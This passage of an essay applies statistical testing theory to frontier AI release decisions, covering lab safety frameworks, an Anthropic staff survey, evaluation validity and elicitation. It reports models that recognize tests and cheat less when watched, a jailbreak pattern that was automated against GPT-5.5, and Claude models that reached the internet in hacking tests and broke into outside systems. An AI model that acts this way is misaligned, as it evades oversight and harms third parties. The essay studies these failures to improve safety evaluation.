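Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was probably harmless. The weak elicitation was more serious, because it makes a model look less capable and therefore easier to release. The effect of the new tasks depends on whether Anthropic chose them before or after seeing the model's results on the old ones, and Anthropic doesn't specify this in its account. Anthropic concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexibility. It doubled the time allowed between evaluations to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

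In October 2024, it also stopped specifying the deciding tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The trigger for autonomy became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more evaluation.

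Meanwhile, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can automate AI research, and has redefined it repeatedly:

| In force from | When a model crosses the threshold for AI research |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | It can significantly advance AI development. |
| March 2025 | Two levels: it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or it can dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. |
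| February 2026 | It can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to the productivity of researchers. |
| July 2026 | AI that only keeps a slowing trend going does not count. |

The July revision made clear that a model does not cross the threshold by doubling the rate of progress if this only keeps the existing trend from slowing. Suppose AI capabilities have been improving each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale. Without AI's help, the pace would now drop to threefold, but AI's help keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years at threefold make ninefold, but the trend has not sped up. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

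The February 2026 rewrite changed much more than one definition. Anthropic had previously implied that it would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI explain that Anthropic dropped this commitment because it believed a lone pause would let less careful companies take the lead. Anthropic also stopped promising that, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would show that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. In return, it began to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more favorably. They note that the old commitment had an escape clause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep.

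In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to models that can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes.

In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The August 2026 risk report covers models as of July 15, a week after the policy's latest revision. According to thezvi, an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for an earlier model. The policy doesn't define what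 score would count as full substitution, so outsiders cannot tell how close 62.8% is.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows what can happen when a model reaches its test cut-offs and the company has not decided what to do next. Anthropic's policy at the time required extra safeguards once a model could fully do the job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had set "rule-out" cut-offs on several automated tests, and a model scoring below them was clearly not that capable.

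Opus 4.6 exceeded two of the cut-offs. It scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks where the cut-off was 0.6, and with the help of experimental software it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, well past the cut-off of 300. It solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard programming problems, just under the cut-off of 22.5. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the thresholds for a straightforward rule-out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

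The survey's 16 respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the results quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, 11 thought this unlikely, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with these, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

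That was not quite accurate. METR reviewed this part of the risk report with access to unpublished material and learned that one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the objection in an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

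METR's other criticisms remained. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50% chance", so 16 people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced a unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. The wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Sixteen people is a small sample, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

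METR was also concerned that Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, since employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But even polite follow-ups can distort a result if only people who gave one kind of answer receive them. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold, and each of 16 respondents independently has an even chance of noticing. All 16 will answer "unlikely" in only about one in 65,000 surveys. If the company then contacts everyone who answered otherwise, and each has an 80% chance of changing their answer, the result will be a unanimous "unlikely" 19% of the time. If that chance is 95%, the result will be unanimous 67% of the time. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question,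 but Anthropic did not follow up with them.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. The evidence from months of use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

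Thezvi asked how many people would have had to say yes to force Anthropic's hand. Anthropic had published no such number, so one cannot work out how often the survey would clear a model that had crossed the threshold. A registered rule would have needed that number and instructions for the follow-ups. For example:

- Each respondent uses the final version of the model for a set number of hours, then gives a probability from 0% to 100%.
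- Before anyone counts the answers, a person with no part in the release sends all 16 respondents the same written question to check that they understood the threshold.
- Anyone who does not answer directly counts as having said "likely".
- If two or more people put the probability at 10% or higher, the company treats the model as having crossed the threshold.

The figures in this example are arbitrary, and nobody knows what error rate such a survey would have. Anthropic could roughly estimate it by asking the same question about every new model and checking the answers a few months later. But the rule would at least have prevented the company from deciding what to do about five awkward answers after reading them.

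Following the rule would also have required little extra from Anthropic. A model that crossed the threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. To avoid relying on subjective judgments about the threshold, Anthropic had promised to write a report to that standard for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have declared that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold and released the model with the same safeguards. Two weeks after publishing the report, it replaced the threshold in the February rewrite.

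### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development as well, but an internal advisory group and the company's leadership judge whether a model has reached either level. OpenAI has repeatedly chosen caution when the evidence was unclear. It treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking in February 2026, each time without definitive evidence that the model had reached the level. Its August 2026 decision to restrict work on Astra followed the same pattern.

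In these cases, OpenAI acted as though its null hypothesis was that the model was dangerous. But the framework does not specify how much doubt is enough, so a later advisory group could treat the same evidence differently. Under some conditions, it also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind adds a step before the judgment. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses tests with alert thresholds that a model should reach before the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking in 2025. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level, but began to test for hacking more often and sped up its work on safeguards. When a model reaches a critical level, Google reviews whether the safeguards have made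 the risk acceptable before releasing it.

An alert threshold is set below the critical level to leave room for error, and crossing it has a consequence even if staff believe the model is safe. This is closer to Neyman's kind of rule than a survey a company turns to once its tests have stopped working. However, the framework does not state the alert scores or how far they are from the critical levels. Reaching an alert threshold also leads to more work rather than a hold, so Google still decides whether to release the model after seeing the results.

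### The case for discretion

Opus 4.6 shows why companies want discretion. It had saturated most of the automated tests, and a rule based on such tests would hold back nearly every later model, safe or dangerous. Such a rule would be like the design with a power of 0.02 that Neyman thought not worth carrying out. Anthropic's judgment that Opus 4.6 could not replace its researchers also seems to have been right.

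But Anthropic had already warned in the system card for Opus 4.5, the previous model, that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult. It could have decided then to use a survey if the tests could not rule out the threshold for the next model, and fixed the questions and the cut-off. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, did not expect the model to be dangerous either, but he saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey. Even if the judgment about this model was sound, it is little evidence of how often the same procedure would clear a dangerous one.

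Companies can also find new ways to assess a model when the old tests fail. In July 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This reasoning is sensible if the first judgment was sound and the comparison covers the dangerous abilities. But small increases in risk can add up over a chain of such comparisons, just as drug quality can decline when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last.

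Some thresholds pose a harder problem because nobody yet understands them well. A company that registers a precise definition of "dramatic acceleration" may discover a case it never considered, as Anthropic did before its July revision. If it follows the old wording, it may hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. It can guard against releasing a dangerous model by holding it even when the rule permits release, which never raises the false-go rate. To guard against holding back a harmless one, it would have to loosen the rule, and it would then need some way to show that it isn't doing so merely because it wants to release the model.

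Strict rules can also tempt companies to avoid triggering them. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. This is a serious objection to thresholds that depend on the company's own judgment. A numerical cut-off is harder to evade once the scores are in, although a company could still choose an easy test or make little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

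A company that fears falling behind can write a condition about competitors into its rule. Anthropic has done something similar by promising to delay development if it has "clear evidence" that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its main competitors have good safeguards. But it has not specified what evidence would be enough, so it would have to decide that when a delay would hurt it most.

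In his comments on the August risk report, thezvi wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have made good decisions so far about what to release and when. But he wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular case "should not count", because they will find it easy to rationalize an exception when they are rushing to release a model. He accepts that they must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones. He wants them to need much stronger justification for doing so, however, especially when a decision is pending, and thinks they should be willing to accept some disadvantage from keeping a rule that now looks foolish.

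A lab could meet much of this concern by tightening thresholds at once but applying looser ones only to models it has not yet begun to evaluate. Anthropic currently has to publish a revision no later than the day it takes effect, so it can apply a looser threshold on the same day outsiders first see it. If it had delayed looser thresholds in this way, it could still have made every revision in the table above, but none could have loosened the threshold for a model whose results it already knew.

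## Errors the calculation does not cover

Suppose the Heron lab follows its plan exactly, sees no failures in 5,650 requests and releases the model. The plan limits the false-go rate to 5%, but that figure covers only sampling error, the chance that a dangerous model happens to do well on the particular requests it received. The calculation assumes that attackers will send similar requests and try no harder than the testers did, and that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. If any of these assumptions is false, the test measures something other than the danger, and the 5% no longer limits how often the lab releases a dangerous model. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

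### What an invalid test does to the false-go rate

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test misses a dangerous capability, and that a dangerous model then passes 95% of the time. In the other 90% of cases the test works, and a model at the danger threshold passes with probability alpha. If alpha is 5%, the true false-go rate is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

or 14%, almost three times the figure in the plan. Lowering alpha to 1% still leaves 0.095 + 0.009, or about 10%.

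| Chance that the test is invalid | Alpha 5% | Alpha 1% | Alpha 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 32.0% | 29.2% | 28.6% |

More trials can't correct for attacks that the test leaves out, and they can make a dangerous model more likely to pass. Suppose attackers know a trick that the test writers don't, and with it they get real help from a model once in 1,000 requests, which is the danger threshold. On the lab's own requests, the model fails only once in 10,000, the same rate as a good model. It therefore passes as often as a good model would, which is 74% of the time in the smallest of the tests worked out earlier (2,995 trials) and 99% in the largest (7,752 trials).

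A lab can calculate alpha from the number of trials, but it has to judge the 10% chance that the test misses something, or at best estimate it from how often similar tests have turned out to do so.

### Trying hard enough

A capable model gets a low score if testers put too little into elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that bring out its full ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one part of elicitation, the number of tokens a model may use. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the team allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, while evaluators typically allow about 64,000. Scores on that exam, on advanced mathematics and on hacking tasks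 kept improving well beyond the usual budgets.

Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, so testing at a fixed budget understates ability more with each generation. A lab that registers the same budget for every new model therefore loosens its release rule over time, even if the wording stays the same.

Other parts of elicitation can matter as much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The paper concludes that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited everything the model can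 do.

This is a serious problem for a release rule, which needs an upper bound. The Heron lab wants to conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Its data can support that only for requests like those in the test, not for requests a more skilled attacker devises next year. Developers accept that tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

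Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about models that act on their own. To assess misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Testers can use a version of the model without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task, and attackers can do neither unless they steal the model. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human knew how to bring out.

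If the score is still rising at the largest budget a lab tried, that is one sign of weak elicitation the lab can see before release. A level score is some reassurance, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten the curve. Without a rising score to alert it, the lab may learn of the problem only when an outsider gets the model to do something the lab's testers could not.

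### Models that recognize a test

A model might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. There were 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 real ones. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best.

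Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real requests, but recognizes 90% of the test requests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test would be 1 in 10,000, so it would pass Heron's first attempt 89% of the time instead of 2.5%. In a test of ability, the equivalent problem is a model that recognizes the test and scores lower than it could.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, and the evidence on whether models act on that recognition is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model showed clear signs of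 recognizing an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples, but it still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly.

Anthropic's August risk report, which thezvi summarizes, describes an experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. The model cheated significantly less when the task was presented as a test for cheating, often reasoning that the testers wanted it not to cheat. Before that training, the same change of wording made no significant difference. Training can therefore produce a model that behaves better when it believes someone is checking, although nobody has shown that ordinary training does so to a dangerous degree.

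If a model's recognition of the test is distorting a result, its behavior should differ between the test and real use, or between realistic and artificial versions of the same request. The lab can also look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model at all because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A low count is weaker evidence, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

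### Requests and tasks that stand in for the real thing

A test can also mislead because its requests differ from those the model will get in use. The ransomware lab expected 20,000 requests a year from people who intend an attack, and accepted up to two extra attacks a year. Suppose 2% of those requests use a trick that is missing from the test, and the trick works one time in ten. The model then answers 400 × 0.1 = 40 of these requests. If it also answers one in 10,000 of the other 19,600, that adds about 2 more. If one answered request in ten leads to an attack, the model causes about four extra attacks a year, twice the limit. This model would still pass the test on its first attempt 89% of the time.

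According to OpenAI, experts at the AI Security Institute found a pattern of text that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's coding tool to build software that reapplied the pattern at every step. A failure rate measured on the plain queries would have been a poor estimate of the rate for people using such software. Test material taken from real conversations can also give a misleading rate, as OpenAI's 21-fold forecasting error showed. A lab can detect this kind of error by grading a random sample of live conversations after release and comparing the failure rate with the one from the test.

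The tasks may also measure a skill that is only loosely connected to the harm. Steph Batalis, a biochemist, gives an example in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026). A model may find errors that testers planted in a published laboratory protocol, but this is not direct evidence that it can help someone work out why an experiment failed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) compared people without biology training who did computer-based tasks using language models with others who had only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology, the average score was 0.277 with the models and 0.051 without.

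*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory. Language models helped them start tasks and get further in the protocols, but did not increase the share who finished within the study period. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

If finishing the laboratory work is what matters, a rule based on the computer tasks would have produced a false no-go, holding back models that added little danger. A stand-in can also clear a dangerous model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a low score is reassuring only if nobody can do the dangerous task without succeeding at the stand-in, because a model that fails the test could still help someone cause the harm by another route. The laboratory trial could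 also miss a danger, since novices who got further in the time allowed might have finished if given more time. An AI lab that runs both kinds of trial will notice when they disagree, and it should decide beforehand which result will govern the release.

### Filters that were switched off

The last kind of error arises after the test, when the system in use no longer matches the one the lab evaluated. Labs often change safeguards for good reasons. For example, after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the filter that blocks dangerous biology requests to block far fewer harmless ones, and checked that it still generally caught harmful ones.

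In its risk report of August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unintended change to its safeguards. Its filters against biological weapons, introduced in May 2025, did not run until April 2026 on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the replies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations, so nobody could find them later without searching the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic thought that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired.

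Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The flagged exercises show that the search could find harmful conversations, but they don't show what share it missed. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk.

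Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and had rated the risk "very low". Anthropic corrected that rating to "low". For separate reasons, it also raised its current rating for misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It added that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed that it did not know about. Thezvi thought this was the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

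Anthropic would not have found this gap by testing the filter on any number of prompts, because the filter worked wherever it ran. A much smaller test would have found it, in which Anthropic sent a few harmful requests through every route people use to reach its models and checked that the filter blocked and recorded each one.

### What a lab can register against these errors

A lab can't calculate the chance that its test is invalid, but it can commit in advance to checking the test's validity and to withholding the model if it finds a problem. It should first register a minimum effort at elicitation. For a hacking test, the plan might require 400 hours of specialist work, a version of the model that does not refuse, and results at three budgets, each ten times the last. If the final budget increase still raises the score by more than a stated amount, the model has not passed, however low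 the score is.

The second is a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability, which should fail the test. Heron's plan already has the graders look for 300 known failures, but that checks only the grading. A full control goes through the whole evaluation, with testers who don't know which model they have. The lab could train a version of Heron 3 to help with ransomware about once in 1,000 requests and require that it fail the evaluation.

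The control's failure rate has to be close to the danger threshold. Suppose a faulty test reveals only a tenth of a model's failures. A control that helps once in 100 requests would still average about 5.65 detected failures in 5,650 trials, and the test would fail it 98% of the time. But the same test would pass a model at the danger threshold 89% of the time.

A good control can do what extra trials cannot. Take the earlier example, with an alpha of 5% and a 10% chance of an invalid test, and suppose that whatever hides the danger in the new model also hides it in the control. An invalid test then catches the control only 5% of the time, and a valid one catches it 95% of the time. If the lab voids every pass where the test missed the control, the false-go rate is

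0.10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.048

which is 4.8% instead of 14%. If only half the possible faults affect the control, the rate is about 9%. A lab can plant only weaknesses it has thought of, so the control is least useful against a danger that nobody has imagined.

Several different controls are better than one, but it takes many to show that a test rarely fails. By the same formula as for clean trials, if a test catches five out of five controls, the result rules out only miss rates above about 45%. To rule out miss rates above 10%, the test would have to catch 29 out of 29.

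A safety margin covers some of what the controls miss. If the lab thinks attackers might get help up to five times as often as its testers did, it can require the test to show a failure rate below 1 in 5,000. With no failures allowed, that takes 14,977 trials instead of 2,995, and a model that fails once in 10,000 requests passes only 22% of the time. The margin protects only against errors up to its own size, so a fivefold margin would not have been enough for GPT-4 Turbo, whose success rate rose fourteenfold with better software.

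Finally, the lab can register validity checks whose failure voids a pass. The figures below are only examples:

| Possible error | Check | What voids a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak elicitation | An outside team spends 200 hours looking for a technique that the test requests do not use | It finds one that gets real help more than once in 1,000 tries |
| Test recognition | Reviewers search the model's reasoning for mentions of testing | More than 5% of replies contain one |
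| Unrealistic requests | Specialists see pairs of one test request and one real attempt, and pick the test request | They are right more than 60% of the time |
| Poor stand-in | A hands-on trial measures the harmful task more directly | It shows more help than the plan allows |
| Changed system | After release, staff compare file hashes and send 50 harmful requests through every access route | A hash differs, or a request gets through. The lab withdraws the model until it has fixed the fault. |

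The plan should also require someone to read the test logs before the lab acts on a pass. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into the systems of three organizations. The company discovered this only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI reported a similar incident.

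As with corrections to the plan, a failed check can turn a release into a hold, but never the reverse. The checks also hold back some good models. If five independent checks each give a false alarm 5% of the time, they will void 23% of deserved passes.

### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart proposed a broader remedy in *Declare and Justify*. They argue that using tests to claim an existing model is safe requires at least three assumptions: the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and the testers have brought out the model's abilities. Predicting that future models will be safe requires several more, such as that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They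 also want development of high-risk systems to stop if the experts do not think the assumptions hold with "very high probability".

If each of the three assumptions has a 97% chance of holding, independently of the others, there is about a 9% chance that at least one is false. A lab with an alpha of 1% would need each assumption to have about a 98.6% chance of holding to keep its true false-go rate at 5%, and few people would claim that much confidence in their list of possible harms.

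Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might cause harm on their own, so their proposal, applied strictly, would stop much of frontier AI development. They would accept that result, but a government unwilling to do so would probably lower the standard until a written explanation is enough. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that completing a documentation checklist cannot show that a measurement supports the claim based on it. It calls for independent assessment where the consequences are severe or the assumptions are contested.

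The proposal also leaves a lot to the experts' discretion. Like OpenAI's Critical level, "adequately justified" is a verbal standard whose error rate cannot be calculated. Still, declaring an assumption gives outside experts something specific to challenge, and they can find faults that a developer has missed, as METR did with Anthropic's survey of its staff.

A lab can make a declaration more useful by registering, next to each assumption, the observation that would refute it and what the lab would then do. Someone could then test the assumption "Our filters run on all traffic" with 50 harmful requests, and the lab would have to act if any got through. This would not help with an assumption nobody realizes they are making. In February 2026, Anthropic might not have listed the contractor platforms, since it had not thought of them as a risk. But an outside reviewer who read that the filters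 ran on all traffic could have asked for a list of every route to the models, which would have included the platforms.

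## What the error rate means once the result is known

Heron 3 passed on its first attempt, with one failure in 5,650 requests, and the executives who approve releases want to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. Alpha does not answer that question, even if every assumption in the Heron lab's plan holds. Alpha is the chance that a dangerous model passes, and the chance that a model that has passed is dangerous can be much higher or much lower.

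### How many released models are dangerous

Suppose 1,000 candidate models go through a release rule with an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%, and the dangerous ones are all exactly at the danger threshold. If 500 are dangerous, the rule releases 25 of them and 400 of the 500 safe models, so about 6% of the released models (25 of 425) are dangerous. If 900 are dangerous, it releases 45 of them and 80 of the 100 safe models, so 36% of the released models (45 of 125) are dangerous.

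| Share of candidates that are dangerous | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Share of releases that are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 720 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 25 | 400 | 6% |
| 90% | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 8 | 86% |

The false-go rate is 5% in every row. If a lab's models grow more capable while its safeguards stay the same, the lab moves down the table even if its plan doesn't change.

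Low power also increases the share of released models that are dangerous. Neyman thought a design with an alpha of 1% and a power of 2% was not worth carrying out. If half the candidates are dangerous, this design releases few models, and a third of those are dangerous, even though its alpha is five times stricter than 5%.

Even if the lab doesn't know how many of its candidates are dangerous, it is guaranteed to release no more than 50 dangerous models on average for every 1,000 it tests. The average would reach 50 only if every candidate were dangerous.

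As with the lamps, alpha is not the chance that a particular decision is wrong. *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (Neyman, 1956) illustrates this with two throws of a fair coin. Before the throws, the chance that the number of heads equals one is a half. If both throws come up heads, putting the observed number into that statement would give a half chance that two equals one, which is false.

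Neyman did accept that one can sometimes calculate the chance the executives want. His 1977 paper describes a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients. If the clinic knew how common each true level was, it could use Bayes's formula to combine that information with a patient's readings and improve each estimate. But the clinic never sees the true levels, only readings with errors in them. An AI lab has the same difficulty, and it has only a few dozen models rather than thousands of patients.

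### Fisher's factory and Pearson's round table

Fisher thought Neyman's theory belonged in factories. He called its proper use there an "acceptance procedure", and Rubin (2020), in *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?*, quotes him as thankful for such procedures "whenever I travel by air". He objected to using the theory in science. A factory inspector who tests 100 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000 knows which batch it is, what standard the bulbs must meet and which test conditions matter. A scientist is unsure of all this, and so can't say exactly what would count as repeating the experiment. Fisher also denied that scientists keep to a fixed significance level, writing that a scientist "gives his mind to each particular case".

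A release decision partly resembles both cases. Like the inspector, the lab must either ship or not, and it has written down its standard. But it doesn't know whether its test requests resemble those that attackers will send. Rubin calls it a "Type III error" when neither hypothesis describes the situation because the conditions differ in a way that matters. A test that leaves out the attackers' most effective method produces this kind of error.

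Fisher's complaint therefore applies more to what a lab says than to what it does. An inspector could say, "We followed a rule that passes dangerous models at most 5% of the time." But the statement "This model is safe" is a scientific claim, and alpha does not measure how well the evidence supports it.

In a 1974 note quoted by Mayo, Egon Pearson, the theory's other founder, regretted that people had concentrated on behavioral interpretations, "to an absurd extent often". He distinguished routine decisions, where long-run results clearly matter, from "an isolated investigation of considerable importance". His example of the second was a comparison of two kinds of naval shell, in which 2 of 12 shells of one kind and 5 of 8 of the other had failed to pierce armor plate. One method gave a p-value of 5.2% and another gave 2.5%. Pearson thought this difference should hardly affect anyone's judgment,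 and that no responsible statistician would "follow an automatic probability rule" in such a case. He saw the statistician's job as contributing to a round-table discussion.

Releasing a frontier model looks more like the case of the shells than like routine inspection. But the two p-values fall on either side of 5%, so under a 5% rule, whoever chooses the method after seeing them also chooses the decision. That does little harm if the people deciding have no stake in the outcome, but at an AI lab most of them do.

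### Two instruments

Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, gave an example in which applying Neyman's criterion leads to an odd recommendation. A scientist takes a measurement with one of two instruments, chosen at random. One instrument is far more precise than the other, and the scientist knows which one was used.

A lab could find itself in the same position. Say that a model is dangerous if its true hacking score is 50 or more, and that a good model has a true score of 40. A quick test measures the score with a standard deviation of 10, and a thorough test with a standard deviation of 1. The lab has an even chance of getting the experts it needs for the thorough test. It could set alpha at 5% for each test separately. Or it could follow Cox's calculation of the most powerful rule and set alpha at 5% only on average (the figures assume that errors follow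 a bell curve):

| | 5% in each test | 5% on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick test: release below | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Thorough test: release below | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| False-go rate, quick test | 5% | 10% |
| False-go rate, thorough test | 5% | almost 0% |
| Average power for the good model | 63% | 69% |

The second rule has the same overall alpha as the first and more power, so it is better by Neyman's criterion. But if the experts were busy and the lab ran the quick test, a model at the danger threshold had a 10% chance of passing. The lab can report 5% only by averaging in the thorough test, which it did not run.

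Cox accepted the second rule for someone who wants only certain long-run properties, though he doubted that wanting them was sensible here. He called the rule "surely no good" for learning from the data at hand. He recommended calculating error rates only over results that are like the actual one in every respect that carries no information about the answer. The lab's choice of instrument is one such respect, because it depended on the experts' diaries, which carry no information about the model.

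A lab can follow this advice and still use a fixed rule, but it has to keep alpha at 5% for each test it might run, which lowers power by 6 points in this example. The same applies to accidents such as the power failure that destroyed 1,000 of Heron's replies. If that happens in one evaluation out of 20 and the lab does not replace the replies, its false-go rate averages 2.6%, but it should report 5.6% for the affected evaluation.

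### The same record from two plans

Some statisticians go much further than Cox and reject any calculation that depends on results nobody saw. *Perspectival Realism and Frequentist Statistics* (Kubiak, 2024) illustrates the dispute with a researcher who tests whether more than half of young koalas are female. She observes 12 koalas, of which 9 are female and the last is male. The p-value is 0.073 if she had planned to stop after 12 koalas and 0.033 if she had planned to stop at the third male, so the same observations are significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

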